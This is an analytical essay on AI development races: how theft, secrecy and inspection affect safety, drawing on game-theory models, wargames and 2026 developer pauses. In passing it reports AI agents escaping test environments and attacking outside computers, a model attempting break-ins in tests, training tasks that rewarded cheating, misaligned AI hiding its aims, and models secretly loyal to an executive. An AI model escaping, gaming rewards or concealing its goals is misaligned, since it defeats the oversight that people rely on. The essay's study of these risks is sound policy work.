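*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level affects the outcome. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

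Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, and neither knows even its own capability, both keep every precaution because cutting safety gains them nothing. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about five percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces a 10% chance of disaster, which cancels the five-point gain.

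If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each sets its safety at half its capability. A weak team cuts safety the most, because it would rarely win otherwise and has little to lose. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader's safety equals the gap between them, up to 1. A leader far ahead can take every precaution and still win, but one with a close rival has to cut safety because the rival could otherwise overtake it by being slightly more reckless.

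The table shows the chance of disaster for two particular pairs of teams and the average over all possible pairs.

| What each team knows | Capabilities of 1.5 and 1.5 | Capabilities of 1.5 and 0.2 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 100% | 0% | 42% |

Real developers know roughly how capable they are, so only the last two rows matter for security. Full information removes the danger when the teams are far apart in capability and makes disaster certain when they are equal. On average it raises the risk of disaster here, which is the paper's best-known result, but this depends on how hostile the teams are. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the same formulas give a 78% chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when it knows both.

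### Letting luck decide part of the race

In this model the highest score always wins, so level teams are especially dangerous because the smallest cut in safety decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but adds luck. A state whose score is higher by an amount d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead counts. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's probability of winning approaches 1, its value in the earlier model.

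In the main numerical example, knowing each other's capabilities makes states safer when m is below about 6 and less safe when it is above. At 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. Openness is therefore safer even when luck plays only a modest part in who wins. Openness helps most when rivals are level, because neither can be sure of winning by cutting corners.

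Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter more early in research and in new fields, and less near the end of a race or in an established field. If they are right, openness about AI could be helpful for years and then become dangerous near the end, when governments would most want to know how their rivals were doing. It is hard to say how reliably the stronger state would win the last stage. The state with more chips should usually win if more chips reliably produce a better model, but if the last step depends on a discovery, a weaker rival might make it first.

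The paper's historical examples suggest that secrecy can either intensify a race or help avoid one. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their force of long-range missiles without proving their claims, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race that secrecy made worse, but the United States kept building after learning it was ahead and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance cannot fully explain the buildup. In the space race, public proof started the rush. President Eisenhower did not prioritise speed in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, meanwhile, assembled nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 without setting off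 a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that each effect is possible but not which is more common.

### What theft would change

Neither model includes theft. A team may learn its rival's capability but cannot take any of it, because chance fixes every capability before the teams make their choices. Teams also cannot spend money on defence or spying. The race has only one round, so a team cannot respond to a theft, steal again, or make an agreement and check that its rival keeps it. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying and agreements to future research, though they cite an estimate that espionage brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

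The models still suggest why theft is so hard to judge. When both capabilities are public and the higher score always wins, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Theft would probably reduce both the gap and enmity, with opposite effects on safety. Levin's concern is that it would narrow the gap, and Bostrom similarly objected that openness leaves leaders unable to pause. But if the loser could also steal the winner's AI, losing would be less terrible and enmity would fall, which is the prize argument.

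Suppose the gap is 0.6 and enmity is 1, so the leader keeps its safety at 0.6. If theft cuts the gap to 0.2 and enmity to 0.5, safety falls to 0.4. If theft cuts enmity to 0.25 with the same 0.2 gap, safety rises to 0.8. The theft of an intermediate model seems likely to lower safety, because it brings the rival closer without guaranteeing it a share of the final result.

It would also matter whether the leader knew about the theft. Suppose a team with enmity 1 is so far ahead that it keeps every precaution, and its rival then steals enough to draw level. If both teams know they are level, neither keeps any precautions and disaster is certain. If the leader does not know, it remains careful, and the thief can win by being only slightly less careful. The danger in this case comes from the leader discovering the theft, but that would be a poor reason to leave thefts undetected, because in a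 longer race the thief could use what it stole to build something more dangerous.

Theft might also bring more competitors into the race. In the example with enmity 1 and capabilities up to 2, having five teams instead of two would raise the average chance of disaster to about 67%, whether or not they knew each other's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. A thief that ran a stolen model badly could contribute to one even if it never won the race.

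One model gives some support to the idea that a rival is safer when it has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state deploys the risky technology only if it catches up. Very hostile rivals behave differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high and less dangerous when it is low. A desperate state that is far behind may gamble, so security that kept it behind could increase the danger. This is a serious argument against early security between bitter enemies, but in these models the trailing state catches up without taking anything from the leader.

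### Being able to trust a cautious rival

Whether information can stop a race also depends on whether each side would still want to race after learning that its rival is being careful. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced but races because it fears that the other will. In the earlier example with two equally strong states, by contrast, a state did better by racing even against a cautious rival, so seeing the rival's caution would not have stopped it.

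That example becomes a trust dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is 50% when one state races and 70% when both do. Each state would expect 50 from racing alone and 60 if neither raced, so it prefers to be cautious if its rival is. But if its rival races, it expects 18 from racing too and only 10 from holding back. Each state now needs to know what the other is doing, and reliable information could be enough to keep both cautious. Information is therefore most useful when leaders think racing is very dangerous even for the winner.

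Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing cannot last, and they can hold AI at a level that safety research has caught up with. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

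Fudenberg and Koh then let the companies hide their progress. A company's new capabilities become visible, and start to bring profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. The longer the delay, the further a company can get ahead before its competitor responds, so it has more to gain from breaking an unspoken arrangement to go slowly. This is the clearest formal support for the view that secrecy feeds a race. But in this model, prompt news of a rival's progress helps even without a copy of its work. The companies in the model also care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

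Experiments with people offer some evidence about how rivals behave when they can see each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took into account their opponent's last move and who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game, in which a player makes one unit of progress per round by developing safely, at a cost, or 1.5 units by developing unsafely. The game lasts at least five rounds, then has a one in five chance of ending after each round, and whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize.

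The behaviour of players who were behind suggests that a government could become more reckless if it sees that it is losing. However, the risk in this game fell on the player who took it, whereas a disaster from AI could ruin both sides. Players also had no way to steal progress or agree to slow down. The experiment is better evidence about how people react to losing than about whether secrecy makes races worse.

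### What happened in 43 simulated races

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to use its AI researchers, and it can keep either decision secret. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players came from universities, think tanks, training courses, AI companies and elsewhere. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

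Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in their games, and teams that had neglected security often discovered late in the game that they had lost their advantage. Surprisingly often, one alliance led in AI research while the other was better at hacking. A successful theft on the last turn could then transform the race, and often made the situation less stable. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

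Secrecy seemed to make some rivalries worse. The facilitators noticed that building up military forces could be less destabilising than building up hacking ability, and suggested this might be because other teams could see the forces. Cheating was also easier to hide. A company might sign a treaty not to advance AI until safety research was complete, then continue in secret.

Agreements usually failed when teams made them late in the game. Teams negotiating under time pressure rarely found terms that both governments accepted, and they often broke the agreements they did reach. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity was not. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although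 the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Teams did better when they began building trust early or paused before AI became that advanced.

These results are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators designed the game, decided what happened when players tried something unusual, and then recalled the patterns for the paper, with record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, including those playing the Chinese government. Players also faced no real consequences for starting a war.

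The rules also produced some of the results. The facilitator made cheating harder when teams had put more effort into verification, so the games are not evidence that verification works. Teams could win by accumulating hacking power, which encouraged theft, and they had to finish within a few hours. Nobody ran two sets of games that differed only in how well teams could protect their models, so we can't tell whether theft made races unstable or teams in close races were more likely to steal. The games are mainly useful for revealing problems that a plan might overlook, such as leaving negotiations until one side is about to win.

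### Whether inspection could replace spying

Verification would have to give a rival government the information it hopes to get from theft, without giving it the model. Letting the rival test a model through an interface, as one participant suggested to Habryka, would prove that the developer has a model at least as good as the one it shows. This could expose a bluff like the Soviet missile claims, but not a hidden lead. As Habryka objected, the developer might show an older model or weaken the one it showed. It could do the latter just by withholding computing power or the model's usual software tools. The developer would also have to limit how many answers the rival got, to keep the rival from training a model on them.

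Monitoring chips addresses the problem of hidden models more directly. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and how long they have been running, they can estimate the largest model it could have trained. But the estimate also depends on the country's training methods. If it may have secret methods that make training nine times more efficient, the same chips could have done the equivalent of nine times as much training. The better a country hides its algorithmic secrets, the less inspectors can learn about its models from its chip count. Hidden chips add further uncertainty.

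*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. It would be easier to check whether a rival was obeying a definite limit, such as a maximum size for training runs. Such a limit also avoids some of the danger in the race models, because inspectors could report that a country was complying without revealing how close behind it was.

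Inspectors on site could link the chip records to the model on display. Suppose a developer declares a large training run. Inspectors check which machines the run uses and, when it ends, record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the rival tests a model through the interface, inspectors check that the machine is running a file with the same fingerprint. This would stop the developer from substituting an older model from a different run. The developer could still have trained a better model at a secret site, improved the declared model afterwards, or taught it during training to hide some of its abilities. Inspectors would therefore need continuing access and permission to test the model in ways the developer had not chosen.

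Inspectors would also have to work quickly. In Levin's example, X needs about four months to train a much better model, so an inspection every six months could miss an entire generation of models. Fudenberg and Koh show that the danger grows with the time a developer has to get ahead unseen. Inspectors must discover cheating before it gives the cheater a lead that its rival cannot make up. As AI research speeds up, they will have less time to discover it.

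Good security could make inspections easier to accept. A government will hesitate to admit foreign inspectors if any of them might steal its best model. A laboratory that has already made it very hard for its own staff to copy the weights can treat inspectors as more people who need access but whom it does not fully trust. Limits on outgoing data, controlled interfaces and logs that nobody can alter would both protect the model and help inspectors. A leader with secure technology also has something to offer a rival. *The IAEA Solution* models an agreement in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

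Secrecy about methods is harder to combine with inspection. An inspector who reads training code may remember the important part, but if the developer hides the code, the inspector may not understand what the chips were doing. The AI Futures Project accepted much of this leakage in its plan for public research. A country unwilling to accept the leakage could rely more on automatic checks that reveal only whether a training run broke a rule, but both sides would have to trust the equipment. The host controls the building, and equipment that stops inspectors from taking secrets out could also help the host hide things from them.

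If a developer shuts out spies several years before anyone can inspect its work, its rivals will have to guess what it is doing in the meantime, and they may not believe that it intends to let inspectors in later. Developers could reduce this risk by designing data limits and tamper-resistant logs with foreign inspectors in mind from the start. They could also allow outside tests before there is a treaty. These tests would not rule out a hidden model, but they would give both sides practice with inspection before they had to rely on it.

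## Whether a protected lead is spent on caution

In Levin's example, X's 17 secure months reduce the danger of misalignment only if X uses them for safety work. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work and gave safety as the reason. This is some evidence of how leading developers behave when security and speed conflict, but it comes from only two companies and mostly from their own announcements. Most of the delays also followed incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside computers, so they are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to the threat of foreign theft.

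### A promise that depends on the lead

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and weakened its promise to pause if it could not put safeguards in place in time. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals, puts preventing the theft and sabotage of its models first among the areas where the company must improve quickly. Anthropic has partly replaced a promise to delay with a plan for security work.

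The new condition follows the argument for early security and makes the promise depend partly on preventing theft. But leads are hard to measure, and executives who want to continue can usually find some test on which a competitor is close behind.

### Work that waited for better defences

On 7 August, OpenAI stopped internal work on its next model, Astra, wherever that work did not meet new security requirements. The night before, it had concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the new requirements include stronger protection and encryption of model weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the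 first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability.

A lack of security clearly caused this delay. It was a small version of the forced stop that some critics of early security hope for, and OpenAI would have had less reason to stop if it had built the same defences a year earlier. However, the stop covered only work that did not meet the requirements, and each project could resume once it met them.

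OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents and to the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems, expand monitoring and test models' behaviour in smaller training runs.

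The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking and that it would release the model soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. The pause therefore lasted about as long as OpenAI needed to satisfy its own requirements. OpenAI did not say that it could pause because it was far enough ahead, though it might have commercial reasons not to discuss that.

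The time did include some work on misalignment. In tests based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the improvement doesn't show what a few extra weeks achieved.

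OpenAI reported that the new defences caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, which is one way to keep strict security from slowing safety research more than other work.

### Anthropic's engineers and its delayed model

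Anthropic began its largest transfer of staff to security in April 2026, several months before it announced the transfer and before it discovered the incidents involving its own agents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

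One reason was that Anthropic's Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company was also using many more autonomous agents and building new infrastructure quickly. Supporters of early security could therefore cite this as a case where a developer gave up some speed partly for fear of theft. But most of the people who moved had been building products, and Anthropic does not say that the effort delayed the training of a more capable model.

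Two interruptions to Anthropic's training that year had other causes. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks and their scoring rules) for about a month because some of them rewarded cheating. After the summer's incidents, it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and used the time to build a monitor that could block escape attempts. The incidents prompted this security work.

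The delay that best fits the case for early security came in November. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve weight protection and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

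During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets. It is replacing outside software with its own, as RAND recommended for SL5, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if progress is not good enough by January.

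Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. Anthropic, a leading developer, slowed down because it feared theft, which it might not have done if it cared only about speed. But its security was incomplete, and finishing that work earlier would have removed one of its two reasons for waiting. It had already spent much of the spring on security, so early work does not seem to rule out later delays, because a more capable model is more tempting to steal and needs stronger protection.

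The six-week delay is short compared with most estimates of the lead. Amodei calls it substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only a tenth to a quarter of the lead over China.

Six weeks is also short compared with the recent acceleration in AI research. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks and kept up that speed for the rest of the year, it would still have made about 77% more progress than in a full year at the old rate.

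### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It says the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did reschedule something. The prospectus is also better evidence than the essay that theft was a real motive, because the company had less to gain from appearing cautious in a list of risks to its business.

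Despite the delay, Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. In October, Amodei had described what sounds like a larger sacrifice, writing that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the closest any developer has come to saying that it spent a lead on caution.

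A company that delays a release may still use the model internally to build the next one. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as slowing development. A delay also prevents rivals from training on the model's answers, so the company may lose revenue without losing much of its technical lead.

Another of Amodei's measures applies to development itself. When Anthropic trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using the model to help build more powerful successors. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic is trying, on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait he would accept if competitors had to do the same. The difference may reflect how much competition limits the caution of even a developer that wants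 to go slower, but Anthropic may simply want to test a short wait before a long one. Tech Trenches points out that safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators have received less, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Habryka worried that security would keep rivals from learning what a developer was doing. The same secrecy is already making it harder for invited evaluators to confirm that a developer is being careful.

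Companies can also be wrong about their own safety. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began the review that found the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's explanation of why it slowed down may be sincere, but it is not an independent check on whether the precautions were adequate.

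### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, the Pacing the Frontier letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as being able to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, and in August the company said it wanted the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

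Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, which called for developers to improve AI more slowly. He was persuaded by AI speeding up the development of its successors and by the Hugging Face attack, which had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. With current models, he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

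His plan has three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wants companies to keep training models and expects progress will still seem fast. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's plan includes stronger protection against theft and unauthorised copying, and restrictions on chip exports, so that China cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. This is the most direct statement by the head of a leading developer that protecting a lead makes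 slowing down possible. It supports something close to Greenblatt's Plan B, in which one country uses its lead to slow down, but gives no particular reason to expect a protected leader to offer China an agreement.

Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China's government seeks power and would be much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States were comfortably ahead. An author from the AI Futures Project similarly expected the trailing party to be keener on a deal. But both sides have to want an agreement, and a comfortable lead may make the United States less interested in one.

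### How large a lead would be enough

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Several had told her that tighter export controls and measures against copying would make the country more comfortable with slowing, but nobody had a clear answer. Officials who have not decided how large a lead is enough can always ask for a larger one. For a year, tests had shown Chinese models to be months behind, yet people still described China as catching up or about to win. Qian concludes that the obstacle is mostly anxiety, which a longer lead may not relieve.

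ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Stopping all copying, including theft, might therefore double the lead, but laboratory security could stop only some of that copying.

Chinese companies' dependence on American work also makes it easier for American companies to slow down without being overtaken. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have fewer new models and methods to copy, so they slow down too. This is one reason ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its own developers without an agreement. Strong security would lengthen the lead but weaken this effect, because a rival that had learned to do without American work would be less affected by an American slowdown.

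Some American officials draw the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate of the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The article also estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for AI. In Levin's example, an advantage of that size would leave X time for caution even after a theft. If that advantage does not make real-world leaders willing to slow down, the extra months from security may not either.

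Anthropic has also described protecting the lead as a goal in its own right. In a paper on competition with China, it argued that the main task for the United States and its allies was "to avoid squandering our advantage". A company can want both a longer lead and a slower pace without contradiction, but a government could adopt only the first goal.

### What the two governments did

The American government came close to doing that. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Yet his administration had been willing to interrupt the use of advanced models for security reasons. According to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Fortune reports that the company suspended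 both models entirely for several weeks to comply.

The order delayed access to existing models without requiring Anthropic to stop developing better ones. This is one case, and the government did not explain its security concerns in detail. But it shows that officials can take security seriously and still want AI development to go as fast as possible, as critics of early security fear.

China's response shows a problem with proposing security measures and a slowdown together. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", while the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had asked for both tighter controls on China and coordination in the same essay, so Chinese officials had some grounds for reading it this way. Their public accusations do not show what China would accept in private,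 but they suggest that it may see measures to protect an American lead as a reason for suspicion.

Despite this, the two governments began to cooperate on a narrower problem without first agreeing on how to protect their models from each other. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help if AI agents attacked computers in the other country, but it would not require anyone to slow down.

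Neither government seems to have said publicly that better protection against theft would make it more willing to negotiate a slowdown. IFP recommends that the American government agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in one of its own facilities, and at the same time use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify limits on automated AI research.

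## How the answer depends on the catastrophe one expects

People who agree about how fast rivals catch up and how leaders behave can still disagree about early security because they fear different catastrophes. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four broad strategies by their risk of loss of control of AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and lasting authoritarian rule. Both work at MIRI and favor the strategy in which the world builds the means to halt AI development. Two of the other strategies differ sharply in how closely AI is guarded. Under "Light-Touch", which resembles the present, companies develop AI with little government interference, and some probably publish very capable models. Under a "US National Project", the government races to build advanced AI, keeps it from spreading, and tries to control its development everywhere.

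In their ratings, moving from Light-Touch to a national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, raises the risks of war and authoritarian rule from medium to high, and leaves the risk of losing control high. These are two researchers' judgements, and a national project would change much more than security. But the ratings fit the arguments so far, since guarding AI closely keeps it from terrorists and also makes whoever holds it more powerful and more frightening to rivals.

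### Misalignment

For someone who fears misalignment, security is valuable mainly because it protects time for safety research, so a lot depends on how much time that research needs. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that a few months are probably not enough. A misaligned AI may hide its aims until it no longer has to, so developers can't find every failure by testing. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and start again with a different design. Some safety methods may also need many more resources, such as ten times as much computing power. He expects the work to take more than a year, and doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did it.

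Security protects little time compared with these needs. If a theft gains a rival four months, as Epoch AI's estimate of the lag suggests, preventing it saves about a ninth of the time needed for a three-year research programme. Plan A would provide ten years, thirty times as much. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's view of the problem should therefore care most about whether security makes an agreement more or less likely. Someone who thinks a careful company could finish the work in six extra months should care more about theft, because four months would be most of that time.

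The four months would also be more useful if AI were already doing the research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people, and finds it plausible that they could solve the problem in a few years. In four months, each would do about 33 years of thinking. But developers would first have to make those researchers trustworthy, which is a large part of the problem.

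Secrecy could make any amount of time less productive, because it keeps outside experts from catching regulators' mistakes. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators mistakenly approve an unsafe AI, probably in the early years.

The AI Futures Project has seen something like this in its tabletop exercises. Roughly ten of its approximately 100 exercises began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and these went better on average. In one of them, however, the players severely restricted computing power for AI development without opening the research to outsiders. Few people could work with the models, so alignment research made little progress over several years. A new American administration then removed the limits, developers rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this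 sort of thing happening roughly twice. Because the players had restricted computing power as well as access, the games do not show how much of the failure came from secrecy.

A developer can avoid much of this drawback by protecting weights more strictly than methods, because outside researchers need to see a training process to find its flaws.

Security can also keep a misaligned model from escaping. In three or four of the exercises, an AI escaped, and the resulting fear led governments to shut down most AI data centres and start rebuilding slowly and openly. Better containment would have prevented the escapes and perhaps also the agreements that followed. The Hugging Face attack had a similar but milder effect, helping persuade Amodei to call for slower development. Leaving a model free to escape would still be a terrible way to get a treaty, because leaders in the exercises usually changed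 their minds too late. By then the escaped AI was hiding on laptops and at least one government was running a covert project.

### Seizure of power by a few people

Theft can break one group's exclusive hold on advanced AI. Someone who fears that a company or government will use AI to dominate everyone else therefore has a reason to hesitate before making theft impossible.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a temporary lead could become permanent. If growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same path. A country six months ahead of its rival has about 9% more output if output doubles every four years, twice as much if output doubles every six months, and four times as much if output doubles every three months. The leader could also use its advantage to buy rare earths, chip materials and sites for power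 stations before others realised their importance.

According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if takeoff is fast enough, the first project to build AGI will at some point determine what happens next for the world. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) The project might give power back to others by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice unless someone stole the weights.

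The risk of concentrated power is a serious argument against perfect security, but a spy who steals a model does not give it to the public. In one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, AI ended up safely under human control, but the American president made himself dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world between them. Both governments had powerful AI, which did not help anyone else.

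Once AI commands weapons, weak security could also let an outsider seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that hacking an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas other kinds of attack only disable it.

Protecting against danger from inside a company requires different measures. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begin using it to gain power for themselves. An ordinary coup needs the help of many people, some of whom may refuse or warn others, but with advanced AI a handful of people might be enough.

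Nobody in this scenario steals anything, so a limit on outgoing data would not hinder the executive. Strict compartmentalisation might even help him, because fewer employees would know what the model was doing. Tamper-proof logs and shared approval of large jobs could stop him, but only if someone outside his command can read the logs and enforce the approvals, since an executive who can dismiss the head of security can probably also exempt himself from such controls.

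He might not need to use the model openly if it had a secret loyalty, meaning that the company had trained it to serve him while appearing to serve its users. Preventing theft does not reveal such a loyalty. Independent experts might detect it by examining the training, which is one reason Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their research. For someone who fears a coup, guarding algorithmic secrets is therefore more worrying than guarding weights.

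A further worry is that governments will merge AI companies to make them easier to protect. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines that possibility. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best security. But it might provoke more serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could also have more weak points than the separate companies. One of the paper's authors gave the example of three laboratories with 100 employees each becoming a project with 1,000.

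Merging would also remove many of the restraints on a developer. No Western competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have little commercial reason to let others use its best systems. Its leaders would work closely with one government and could more easily hide a secret loyalty. The government could write checks and balances into the project's design, but Forethought doubts that they would hold once the project had enormous power. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

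People who fear concentrated power have a reason to support some early security, because the government has less need to merge several companies if they are already well protected. If it discovers late that all of them are vulnerable, a single guarded project may look like the only quick solution. A commenter on Forethought's work objected that several companies would never be as secure as one, because a thief can choose the weakest. That is another reason to improve security at all the leading companies, not only the strongest.

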